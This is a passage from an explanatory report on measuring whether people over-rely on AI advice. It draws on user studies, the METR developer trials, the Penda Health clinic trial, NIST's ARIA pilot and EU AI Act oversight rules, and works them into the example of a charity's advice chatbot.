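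Cognitive forcing interrupts people so that they think before they accept advice. *To Trust or to Think* (2021), the best-known study of this technique with AI, used a simulated system. Its 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, identified the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement. The AI misidentified the ingredient in a quarter of the meals. Some participants had to ask for the AI's suggestion, give their own answer first or wait 30 seconds to see it. Others saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately.

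When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people repeated its mistake in 48% of answers with cognitive forcing and 64% when they saw the suggestion immediately. In these cases, they chose the right ingredient 27% of the time with forcing and 8% without it, but people who had no AI were right 49% of the time. Over all the meals, forcing made almost no difference to accuracy, which was 57% with it and 56% without it.

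These figures imply that forcing lowered accuracy from about 72% to 67% on meals where the AI was right. Those meals were three times as common as the others, so the 5-point loss on them nearly cancelled the 19-point gain on the rest. If the AI had been right 95% of the time and the effects had stayed the same, forcing would have reduced overall accuracy by almost 4 points. People also rated the systems that used forcing as more complex.

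Later work has adapted cognitive forcing to language models, with mixed results. Withholding the AI's answer, as Bo and colleagues did, is one form of it. Studies have produced conflicting results on whether asking people for an initial answer reduces overreliance. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) applied forcing to writing tasks in which the AI produced a plan and a draft. Before reviewing the draft, some of the 214 participants answered questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, some considered how changing a step would affect the result, some did both and some did neither.

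Looking for assumptions reduced overreliance the most and did not increase mental effort. Combining the two exercises did not work better and may have been worse. Participants thought the exercise about changing a step was more helpful, another case where people preferred a design that did not perform best. Ghosh and colleagues set out to measure overreliance but not underreliance, so their results don't show whether people also rejected more good drafts.

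### Which changes help people tell right from wrong

Links to accurate sources have the best evidence of helping people tell right advice from wrong, although they added about 20 seconds per question. Disclaimers and two-sided arguments might also help, but each result comes from a single study and could be due to chance. One-sided explanations mainly make people more willing to agree with the AI. Highlighting uncertain words mainly makes them less willing, as did withholding the answer in the bean-estimation task. Confidence labels can make people more or less willing to agree, and they help people spot errors only to the extent that the model's confidence reflects its accuracy. Cognitive forcing makes people catch more errors, but it can also make them reject enough correct advice to cancel the benefit.

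Sources may work better because people can check the answer against them. The highlighted path in Vasconcelos and colleagues' largest mazes also helped people check the answer, because they could see when it passed through a wall. A polished explanation or a general warning does not show people where the mistake is.

A change that only makes people rely less on the chatbot can still be worthwhile if wrong advice does enough harm, as in the charity's example. But it becomes harder to justify as the chatbot improves, because there are more right answers for people to reject by mistake. About half the answers were wrong in each of the experiments by Kim, Bo and Palod and their colleagues. A chatbot that is right 98% of the time gives a volunteer 49 right answers for every wrong one. For such a chatbot, the charity would do better to start by testing a link to the exact line of the handbook,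 and to compare it with both the warning label and the plain answer.

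## Measuring use at work and over time

An online test of the charity's warning label would take each volunteer about an hour. On the advice line, she would see the label for months and might stop reading it by the autumn. She would also have callers waiting, and would have to answer to her supervisor if a caller lost money. She knows things an online participant doesn't, such as which benefit rules changed in April. She can also close the chatbot and go back to the handbook, whereas many short studies show participants the AI's answer whether they want it or not.

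These differences don't all affect the result in the same direction. Responsibility may make a volunteer check more than an online participant would, while a queue of callers and months of habit may make her check less. Volunteers can also choose not to use the chatbot, which reduces its overall effect. If it raises accuracy by 10 points on the calls where they open it, and they open it on half of their calls, accuracy on the advice line rises by only 5 points.

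### Field designs

A field study measures people doing their own work. The table shows how the charity might use the main designs.

| Design | What the charity would do | Main threat |
|---|---|---|
| Randomize tasks | Let chance decide, call by call, whether the volunteer may use the chatbot | Volunteers avoid or abandon the calls they would hate to handle without it |
| Randomize people | Give the chatbot to half of the volunteers in each branch | Volunteers who have it pass its answers to colleagues who don't |
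| Randomize sites | Give it to half of the branches | With few branches, one unusual branch can change the result |
| Staged rollout | Start branches in different months and compare them with those still waiting | The early branches may have been improving anyway |
| Usage logs | Record what volunteers open, type and send | Volunteers choose when to use the chatbot, and a log can't show how carefully they read |
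| Diaries | Ask volunteers to write down each day what they used and why | People drop out, and keeping a diary may change what they do |

A staged rollout is often the easiest to arrange. Suppose the branches that start in March go from 20 calls a day per volunteer to 26, while the branches still waiting go from 20 to 22. The estimated effect is the difference between the two changes:

effect = (26 − 20) − (22 − 20) = 4 calls a day

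Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It assumes that, without the chatbot, both sets of branches would have changed by the same amount. The assumption fails if the March branches asked to go first because they had energetic new managers, so the charity should choose the order at random.

### Developers who thought AI had made them faster

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial that the research organisation METR ran with 16 software developers, who had worked on their large open-source projects for five years on average. The developers listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided, for each task, whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor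 with a built-in AI assistant, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. They completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average.

Developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

The developers timed their own work, and their records showed that AI slowed them down even though they believed it sped them up. Their forecasts for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the real times, so they could tell long tasks from short ones but not predict how AI would affect either. An evaluator who only asks users whether a tool saves them time may be told that it does when it actually slows them down.

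Developers in the study by Becker and colleagues accepted less than 44% of the code the AI generated, and spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. The researchers also found evidence that AI helped less because the projects were large and the developers already knew them well. They warn against generalising the results to small new projects or unfamiliar code.

### Why METR's follow-up was hard to interpret

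In August 2025, METR began a second experiment using newer tools, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) gives the results of both.

| Group | Change in time when developers could use AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Late 2025, 10 returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

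METR considers the later figures unreliable, mainly because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they feared the coin flip would mean doing them without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers more reluctant.

When developers hold back from a study tasks that AI would speed up, the study underestimates how much time AI saves. Suppose a developer has 100 one-hour tasks, and AI would halve the time on 50 of them and make no difference to the rest. The true saving is 25%. If she holds back 30 of the tasks that AI would speed up, the remaining 70 take 60 hours with AI instead of 70, and the study finds a saving of 14%.

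Even the time measurements became doubtful, because some developers worked on something else while an AI agent did the task. One developer did not finish any of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

The 19% slowdown therefore describes early 2025. METR thinks developers were probably faster with AI by early 2026, and Anthropic has released several stronger coding models since Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In the follow-up, the estimate for the original developers went from 19% slower to 18% faster, though *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI programming, says it was essentially unchanged.

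METR is considering running shorter, better-paid experiments and randomizing developers instead of tasks. A developer who must work without AI for the whole study has no reason to hold back particular tasks, but people who depend on AI are even less likely to sign up.

Another approach is to infer productivity from output, so that nobody has to work without AI. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. He calculates that coding agents at least doubled researchers' effective output, if each line is as good and as concise as before. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. His calculation also can't help people studying verification, because it assumes the quality of each line, which is what they most want to know.

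### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company where, in June 2025, the chief technology officer set a target for engineers to double the number of code changes they merged into the product within a year. The study used records of 802 developers and 196,212 proposed changes from January 2024 to April 2026.

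Proposed changes per active developer more than doubled, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Developers had started using AI tools in different months, so He and colleagues used difference-in-differences to estimate how much of the rise was due to AI. Their main estimate is that AI raised a developer's output by 46% at the level of use in April 2026. About 12% came as soon as the developer started, and the rest built up with use, so a short trial would have missed most of the effect.

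The size of the gain is uncertain. Developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, and productive developers accumulate AI-written code faster. Two methods that compared users only with people who had not yet started using AI gave average gains of 14% and 18%, but neither gain was statistically significant at the 5% level.

The number of proposed changes grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level.

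| Share of proposed changes | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without comment | 50% | 50% |
| Automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

Developers proposed about 310 changes for every 100 they had proposed before. If the percentages apply to the same periods, the number of changes that people commented on rose from 39 to about 65, so people did more reviewing in total. But the number that nobody reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

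Measured review rates depend on how researchers group and weight the data. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analyses code changes at 224 organisations, mostly AI developers. People reviewed about 80% of changes with no trace of AI, and the rate for changes with traces of AI was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. This gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people accounted for it. AI may also have written some of the changes that showed no trace of it.

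Comparisons between AI and human work can also mislead because the tasks differ. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), changes by AI agents merged faster on average than changes by people, possibly because some agents got easier jobs. When He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, the AI-written ones took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review.

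### What a flat revert rate shows

A revert is a change that undoes an earlier one, usually because something broke. At He and colleagues' company, reverts fell slightly as a share of all changes. This is evidence against a sudden rise in obvious breakages, but weak evidence that people were still checking well, because somebody has to notice a fault before undoing it:

revert rate = share of changes with faults × share of faults noticed × share of noticed faults fixed by a revert

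Suppose 4% of changes have faults, developers notice half of the faults, and they fix half of those by reverting the change. The revert rate is 1%. If 8% of changes have faults but developers notice only a quarter of the faults, the revert rate is still 1%.

Developers can also fix a fault with a new change. Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6 times at the April 2026 level of AI use, compared with 1.8 times for all changes. He and colleagues can't tell whether the extra fixes dealt with old faults or with new ones in AI-written code. They found no sign that developers followed their AI-written changes with a burst of bug fixes, but they couldn't check whether a fix touched the same files as the earlier change.

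They describe the merge rate as essentially flat too, but the share of changes that did not merge rose from 9% to 15%. Reviewers may have rejected more changes, or developers may have abandoned more.

Other companies may have fared worse. *Vibe Coding* cites data from the vendor Faros AI on 22,000 developers up to May 2026, in which review time, bugs per developer and incidents per change all grew several times faster than output.

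To check whether its reviewers still catch mistakes, a company could plant known faults in a random sample of changes, block those changes from merging, and count how many faults the reviewers find. Running the same test on its AI reviewers would show whether they make up for the missing human reviews.

### AI alerts in Kenyan clinics

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reported better results from Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a year's internship, treat most patients there. Penda's first AI tool gave advice only when a clinician clicked a button, and clinicians used it in about 60% of visits.

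Its successor, AI Consult, used GPT-4o to check the patient's record in the background as the clinician filled it in. A green mark meant no concerns, and a yellow one meant advice that the clinician could open or ignore. A red alert meant a safety risk, and the clinician had to acknowledge the alert before continuing but didn't have to follow its advice.

Penda randomly gave the tool to half the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. The study covered almost 40,000 visits between January and April 2025. The tool also ran silently for the other half, so the researchers knew which alerts those clinicians would have seen. Doctors who didn't know which clinicians had the tool then rated the notes from a random sample of visits.

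In the main period, from March, clinicians with the tool made 32% fewer errors in taking a patient's history, 10% fewer in ordering tests, 16% fewer in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment. These are relative reductions; the share of visits with a treatment error fell from about 57% to about 49%.

The tool had done much less in its first month. About 35% to 40% of visits ended with an unresolved red alert, whether or not the clinician could see it. Penda then made the software faster, had colleagues coach users and showed clinicians how they compared with their peers. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the rest. The reduction in treatment errors was only 4% in the first month, which could be due to chance, so evaluators who stopped there might have concluded that the tool hardly worked. Penda made several changes close together, so the study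 can't separate the effect of coaching from that of faster alerts.

The rate of unresolved alerts measures compliance, not appropriate reliance. Raters found an error in 46% of cases when the last alert about a diagnosis was red and in 21% when it was green. The alerts were therefore informative, but clinicians who followed every red one would often have changed a diagnosis that the raters accepted.

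The share of visits in which clinicians with the tool triggered a red alert at the start also fell over time, from 45% to 35%. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign of learning. Clinicians may have become better at medicine, or better at writing notes that satisfied the software. The raters couldn't tell which, because they saw only the notes. Penda could test for learning by switching the tool off for some experienced users and having someone observe their consultations.

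Notes and decisions were better with the tool, but visits took longer, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it. The benefit to patients is unproven. About a week later, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. Fewer than 40% of patients answered the follow-up call.

OpenAI made the model, paid for the study, selected the raters and took part in the analysis. Seven of the 18 authors worked at OpenAI, and most of the others worked for Penda. Random assignment and blind rating limit how much those interests could affect the results, but independent trials are still needed.

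*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a later trial at Penda's clinics. The trial is only partly independent of the first study, because three of its authors worked on both. It randomized 103 clinical officers, enrolled 9,691 patients and counted treatment failures within 14 days. Clinicians made better decisions, but patients' short-term outcomes did not change significantly, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. Such failures are rare in primary care, and the trial's co-author Bilal Mateen estimates in WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

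### Patients who kept a diary

Penda's records cover what happened in the clinic. In *More than Decision Support*, Cao, Ji and colleagues (2026) used diaries to study how patients use chatbots between appointments. For four weeks, 25 patients in China recorded what they asked language models and doctors, and why. They then gave interviews about their entries.

One patient with an inflamed ear went to hospital after two chatbots told her it could be serious and recommended an examination. A patient with thyroid cancer had a chatbot compare three operations before she chose one. Another asked a chatbot every day after surgery about her recovery, diet and sleep.

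A study of a single conversation could record whether the patient with the ear problem believed the chatbots, but it would end before the hospital visit, where a doctor could check what they had told her. It would also miss how the advice affects later decisions. A patient who has already compared three operations will ask her surgeon different questions, so the chatbots can influence her treatment even if she never follows their recommendations. An evaluator who wants to measure reliance over the course of an illness has to decide which of these later decisions to count.

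The diaries can't show how often patients use chatbots in ordinary life. Participants described consultations on 587 of 700 possible days, and 478 of those entries involved only a language model. But they earned $1.50 for each day with a consultation and nothing for other days. The sample was mostly women in their twenties who already used AI, and of the 42 people who joined, 17 left or wrote too little to include. The study also had no reference answers to check the advice against, so it describes how patients came to rely on the advice but not whether they were right to.

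### Following checking and skill for months

None of these studies repeatedly tested whether the same people caught known errors, or whether they could still do the work without AI. The records from He and colleagues cover 28 months but count reviews, not the faults reviewers found. Korom and colleagues followed alerts for 11 weeks, and Cao and colleagues' diaries lasted four weeks.

The charity could measure both by randomly assigning half of its branches to start using the chatbot in January and the other half in July. In June, volunteers in all branches would answer new questions with only the handbook. If the January branches score 68% and the others 74%, six months with the chatbot has probably lowered volunteers' unaided accuracy by about 6 points.

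To measure how well volunteers check the chatbot's answers, researchers would pose as callers and ask questions that it has been set up to answer wrongly. Suppose volunteers in branches that start in January catch 60% of the errors that month and 45% in July. They may have grown careless, or an update may have made the errors harder to spot. Branches that start in July can help separate these explanations, because their volunteers see the same new errors but have not had six months to grow careless. If they catch 55%, harder errors account for about 5 points of the fall and carelessness for about 10.

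Some volunteers will drop out over six months, so the charity should compare each volunteer's July result with their own from January. It should also report how well those who left had checked before dropping out.

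## Adding human measures to an evaluation framework

The charity can't run a six-month trial every time its supplier updates the chatbot. Many updates need only a cheap test of the model, so the charity has to decide in advance which test results would justify a study with people.

### When a human study can change the decision

Suppose the charity will adopt the chatbot only if volunteers who use it get at least 70% of answers right. In the 200-question example, the volunteer alone was right on 60% of questions, the chatbot alone on 80%, and both on 50%. If she keeps every answer on which they agree and otherwise picks one of the two, her assisted accuracy could range from 50% (she picks the wrong answer in every disagreement) to 90% (she always picks the right one). The 70% target falls inside that range, so the solo scores can't show whether she would meet it. Testing her with the chatbot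 can measure this directly, and in her study she got 76.5% of answers right.

The charity could reject a weaker chatbot without a human study. If the chatbot were right on 45% of questions, the volunteer on 60%, and both on 40%, at least one of them would be right on 60 + 45 − 40 = 65%. No volunteer choosing between the two answers could then reach 70%. The calculation assumes that the chatbot receives the full question, and users who leave out facts can do worse than the range suggests.

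Some claims about an AI system must be tested with people, whatever the system's scores. If a supplier argues that errors don't matter because a trained person reviews every answer, only a test with reviewers can show how many errors the reviewers catch.

The table lists four tiers of testing in the order the charity would run them. The hours are made up, but they give an idea of the proportions.

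| Tier | Question it answers | Example | People's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | How often is the chatbot wrong, and on what? | Two specialists each spend 10 minutes on each of 200 questions | 67 hours |
| Proxy | Does its wording invite people to accept wrong answers? | Someone sorts the opening phrases of the same 200 answers | 3 hours |
| Controlled user study | Do volunteers do better with it, and do they catch its errors? | Two arms of 139 volunteers, an hour each | 278 hours |
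| Field monitoring | Do they still catch errors at work, months later? | 100 test calls a month, 10 minutes each for caller and volunteer | 33 hours a month |

Most of the first tier's cost is the specialists' answer key, which the later tiers can reuse. Proxies are cheap because someone else has already done the work with human participants. Simulated users are also a proxy, and they have the weaknesses seen in the medical trial.

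For the last tier, *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, by Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, proposes exercises that test whether a person can recognise mistakes in AI-generated advice. The paper counts a missed mistake as overreliance only if the person would have decided better alone, so the charity also needs to know how well volunteers decide without the AI.

After each update, the charity can repeat the first two tiers. It should repeat the user study if the error rate or the kind of error changes markedly, if the wording becomes more confident, or if the chatbot gets a new screen, new users or a new task. It should write down what counts as a marked change before the update arrives, because it may be tempted to call a change small when it has to meet a supplier's deadline.

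### From a risk to a study

*Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2024) shows how to turn a general worry into a test with people. In its original three-stage framework, the evaluator identifies the risk, describes the context of use, and then chooses the evaluation's parameters, including what to measure.

In one of their examples, the risk is persuasion and the context is a bad actor using a language model to write manipulative political messages. They propose college students and political consultants as participants, because expertise may change how much the model helps.

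For the charity, the first stage might identify the risk that callers lose money through overreliance. In the second stage, Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish deliberate misuse, unintended harm to the user, and unintended harm to someone else. The charity's case is the third kind, so volunteers' satisfaction is a poor measure of success. They also distinguish five ways of working with a model. A volunteer who asks for a savings limit during a call is using the model in "assistive" mode and keeps control of the task. In "directive" mode, she tells it to write the whole letter and may never form her own answer, so a study of letters can't rely on initial answers.

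An evaluation can most easily go wrong at the third stage. Ibrahim and colleagues list measures including satisfaction surveys, the number of queries and revisions, the time between queries, adherence to the AI's suggestions and the quality of the finished work. Adherence is the closest of these to reliance, but the charity would have to count adherence to right and wrong suggestions separately.

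In a revised version, Ibrahim and colleagues reorganise their advice around scenarios, effects on people, and the form of human participation. They call a test interactive if it follows an exchange over several turns or measures an effect on users, so a good simulation can be interactive, while a study in which people rate single replies is static. Some harms appear only after several turns, and others build up from replies that look harmless individually. For example, twenty replies in a row that agree with a volunteer might persuade her to stop checking, even if each one is unremarkable.

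They also explain how the tiers can inform one another. Once an experiment with people has shown that some behaviour of a model affects users, evaluators can look for that behaviour with a low-cost automated test. The experiment needs to come first because evaluators can't tell how well an automated test reflects effects on people until they have compared it with human results.

HALIE, an older framework, is useful for spotting gaps in an evaluation plan. *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (Lee, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) applied it to social dialogue, question answering, crosswords, summarising and writing metaphors, using logs of each step that the user and the model took. According to *Interactive Natural Language Processing* (2023), HALIE widens ordinary evaluation to cover the process, such as the user's edits, as well as the finished output. It also adds the user's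 judgement to that of outsiders, and preferences such as enjoyment to measures of quality.

Two options on each of the three dimensions make eight possible kinds of measure, and a benchmark usually covers only one, an outsider's judgement of the quality of the output. Lee and colleagues found that models that performed better on their own did not always perform better with users. The models they tested predate ChatGPT, so the scores are out of date. For the charity, the scheme also needs a measure of whether volunteers' edits remove mistakes, because a log of edits shows only that a volunteer changed a letter.

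### What NIST's pilot measured

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tried to combine three levels of testing in one programme, Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). According to the *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024), model testing confirms claimed capabilities, red teaming stress-tests the application, and field testing examines how people engage with AI in regular use.

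*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports on the pilot, in which five organisations submitted seven applications. The pilot used harmless tasks in place of more serious ones. In TV Spoilers, the chatbot had to discuss a series without giving away the plot, as another system might have to protect private or dangerous information. Meal Planner tested whether the chatbot respected dietary needs, and Pathfinder tested whether it confidently gave false travel information.

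Model testing used fixed prompts, such as a request for a hamburger recipe for someone with coeliac disease. Red teamers tried to make the safeguards fail. Field testers asked about a series, meal or trip of their own and then filled in a questionnaire. Seven annotators labelled 508 of the resulting dialogues.

NIST combined the labels and questionnaire answers in "measurement trees", which combine groups of items into a score for each level, then combine the level scores into an overall score. The table shows the examples NIST (2025) published, scored from 0 to 10, where higher means riskier.

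| | Application A, Pathfinder | Application B, TV Spoilers | Application C, Meal Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

The overall score in each column equals the highest of the three above it. Readers can't use the columns to rank the applications, because each column combines a different application with a different task. *Branching Out* (2025), a paper on measurement trees, also notes that the pilot's results don't yet account for measurement uncertainty.

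Scores in the same column can differ sharply between levels. The meal planner looked much riskier with fixed prompts than with field testers, possibly because the prompts combined awkward demands, including a nut allergy and a preference for raw food, while ordinary users may have asked for something simpler. An evaluator with only the fixed-prompt score would have overestimated the problems these testers had, and one with only the field score might have missed what happens to a user with several dietary needs.

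The TV application shows why the individual items matter. Its field risk score of 5, the highest of the three applications, was the median of five items. Testers typically rated it near the safe end for accuracy and gave it the lowest possible risk for revealing spoilers, but their middling ratings for helpfulness, completeness and satisfaction determined the median. The application may have been cautious and rather useless, which calls for a different fix than inaccuracy or spoilers would.

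The pilot collected opinions about trust and reliance but didn't quite measure either. Field testers rated their agreement with "I trust the application" and "I can rely on the application", but neither item enters the example scores. A question about how likely the tester would be to cook the meal or take the trip also records an opinion. The questionnaire has no item on whether testers looked anything up. It's therefore impossible to tell from the published scores whether people followed right answers and rejected wrong ones.

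ARIA's "field testing" also differs from field monitoring. *Reality Check* (2025), which argues for this kind of evaluation, says field tests take place in a controlled and protected environment. They resemble the charity's user study more than its test calls, and without a comparison group they can't show whether the application improved on what people would otherwise have used. They do have an advantage over benchmarks, because a model is less likely to have seen the questions during training when thousands of testers write their own prompts.

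NIST's publications since the pilot have been about evaluation methods. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft whose comment period closed on 6 October, gives organisations a four-stage method for building their own assessments. In September 2026, NIST also published a planning manual for ARIA-style evaluations. The charity could use either to organise its tests, but would still have to add known errors, a comparison group and a record of checking.

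### Wording as a proxy for reliance

People rely more on a chatbot when its reply begins "I'm certain it's" than when it begins "It could be". Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) measured this difference in *REL-A.I.* with a trivia game. Participants saw a question and the opening words of an AI's reply, but not its answer. They could rely on the AI or say that they would look the answer up later. When participants played for points, relying on the AI gained them points if it was right and lost them points if it was wrong, while choosing to look the answer up scored zero.

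Because the answer is hidden, people have to rely on the wording. For the same reason, an earlier study, *Relying on the Unreliable*, used questions about capitals that few participants would know, such as Palau's.

In one experiment, people relied on the AI 95% of the time when it expressed certainty and 10% of the time when it expressed doubt. When it used moderate phrases such as "I'm pretty sure it's", they relied on it 52% of the time if it usually sounded certain and 57% if it usually sounded doubtful. In another experiment, people relied on the AI more often after moderate phrases for university mathematics (59%) than for law (50%).

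An evaluator can turn these rates into a cheap score for a particular model:

invited reliance = sum over types of phrase of (share of answers that open with it × share of people who rely on it)

Suppose 20% of the chatbot's wrong answers open with certainty, 50% with a moderate phrase and 30% with doubt. The invited reliance for wrong answers is then 0.2 × 95 + 0.5 × 52 + 0.3 × 10 = 48%. If the split for right answers is 60%, 30% and 10%, their invited reliance is about 74%, so the wording helps users somewhat to tell right answers from wrong ones. If an update changed the split for wrong answers to 50%, 40% and 10%, their invited reliance would rise to 69%, nearly the same as for right answers. The charity would then have good reason to run a new user study, even if the error rate had stayed the same.

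The score predicts little beyond how users react to wording. It leaves out what users already know and the content of the answer, so a user who would notice that a payment of £9,000 a week is absurd counts the same as one who wouldn't. Choosing to look something up later also takes less effort than looking it up. Participants were all in the United States, their pay did not depend on their points, and each exchange lasted a single turn. Zhou and colleagues excluded plain statements such as "The answer is" because people so rarely override them, so the score doesn't cover most of a chatbot's answers if it mostly writes plain statements.

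Zhou and colleagues drew on nine studies with 450 participants. In the abstract of the version published in 2025, they report their best-known result, that polite openings such as "I'm happy to help!" make people see a model as more competent and rely on it 30% more. In the 2024 version, however, the 30% is a difference between participants grouped by how competent they thought the AI was. The greetings themselves raised reliance by an average of 1.7%. People who find an AI competent may differ in many ways from those who don't, so a developer who removed the greetings should expect an effect closer to 1.7% than to 30%.

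### What developers and institutes report

Most safety evaluations stop at the first tier. Ibrahim and colleagues cite reviews from 2023 and 2024 which found that most evaluations examine a model's individual responses to prompts that researchers wrote. Those that involve people or longer conversations are mostly red teaming, which assumes that the user means harm and so doesn't cover the volunteer who copies a wrong deadline in good faith.

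One exception is a 2025 study by Phang and colleagues, which examined emotional well-being by pairing an analysis of millions of ChatGPT conversations with repeated surveys of the users. This is field monitoring on a much larger scale than the charity could manage, but it doesn't measure whether people catch mistakes.

Some people inside these organisations want more measurement of this kind. The 2025 position paper on overreliance by Ibrahim and colleagues has co-authors affiliated with OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. It argues that evidence of harm from overreliance is scarce partly because valid measures are scarce. That is plausible, but a lack of measurements is not evidence that the problem is large. The views of a few co-authors also don't show what their employers test.

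The reviews are too old to show what the system cards of 2026 (developers' reports on their models' tests and risks) contain, so a buyer has to check each card. A heading such as "overreliance" isn't enough. The test behind it should have people make decisions with the model, include some answers that the evaluators know are wrong, and record what people do with those answers. A card may report a score for made-up facts, red teaming and a persuasion experiment, and still contain no evidence on whether users verify the model's answers. The score describes only the model, red teaming shows what a determined attacker can extract, and a persuasion experiment shows whether people change their minds, which can happen for good reasons.

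### Human oversight in European law

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The category includes systems that public authorities use to assess who qualifies for benefits. It probably doesn't include the charity's chatbot, which only helps volunteers give advice.

The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of the tendency to rely on its output automatically or too much, which the Act calls automation bias.

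Making overseers aware of automation bias is easier than getting them to resist it. A developer could provide a warning and a training session, and a benefits officer could pass a quiz on automation bias but still accept wrong advice later that day. Doctors with 20 hours of training on language models still scored lower with flawed advice than with sound advice. Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch and no method for measuring it. The Act leaves technical detail to European standards. Anyone who relies on such a standard should check whether it requires results from tests with users, or only documents and features such as an override button.

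The Act goes further for certain biometric identification systems, generally requiring at least two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. If each person catches 40% of false matches and their misses are independent, together they catch 1 − 0.6² = 64%. If both tend to miss the same false matches, the second check adds much less. Testing both people on known false matches would show how much their misses overlap.

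Under an amendment in force since July 2026, the duties for high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on their type. Developers therefore have time to run user studies before they must claim that oversight works.

### A results sheet

The sheet below reports the original volunteer's 200 questions. The figures for confidence, checking and time are new and made up, as are the details of the volunteer and the model. The last column gives a claim that nobody could support without that entry.

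| Entry | Result | Claim that depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteer alone | 60% right | The chatbot makes her more accurate |
| Chatbot alone, replying in free text | 80% right | She improves on the chatbot's answers |
| Volunteer with the chatbot | 76.5% right | The chatbot's accuracy carries over to use |
| Volunteer with the handbook | Not measured | The chatbot is better than the current tool |
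| Right advice accepted after a wrong initial answer | 45 of 60 (75%) | She doesn't waste good advice |
| Wrong advice rejected after a right initial answer | 8 of 20 (40%) | She resists bad advice |
| Confidence gap | Expects 88% of the chatbot's answers to be right, 8 points too many | She knows how accurate it is |
| Answers checked against a source | 14 of 40 wrong ones, 36 of 160 right ones | She reviews its answers |
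| Chatbot's errors caught | 8 of 40 (20%) | Human review is a safeguard |
| Average time per question | 2.4 minutes with the chatbot, 3.1 without | The chatbot saves time |
| Population | One volunteer with three years' experience | The result applies to other volunteers |
| Model version and settings | Version 4.2, handbook search on | The result applies to the chatbot now in use |
| Dates of testing | 1–12 June 2026 | The answer key matched the rules in force |

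The sheet supports the claim that this volunteer did better with the chatbot than without help, but not that the charity should replace the handbook, which wasn't tested. She might have scored 78% with the handbook, in which case the chatbot would be quicker but slightly worse. An evaluator should include a row for any untested condition and mark it "not measured", because readers are unlikely to notice a missing row.

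Two entries describe the same eight answers. The first gives them as 40% of the wrong advice that contradicted a right initial answer, and the second as 20% of all the chatbot's errors. A supplier advertising human review will prefer the first figure, but the second matters to callers because the chatbot's other 32 errors reached them.

Reporting only the overall percentage would make her checking look better than it was. She checked a quarter of all answers, but 26 of the 40 wrong ones went out unchecked. With both counts on the sheet, the charity can see that she was somewhat more likely to check wrong answers than right ones, and that most of the room for improvement is in the answers she didn't check.
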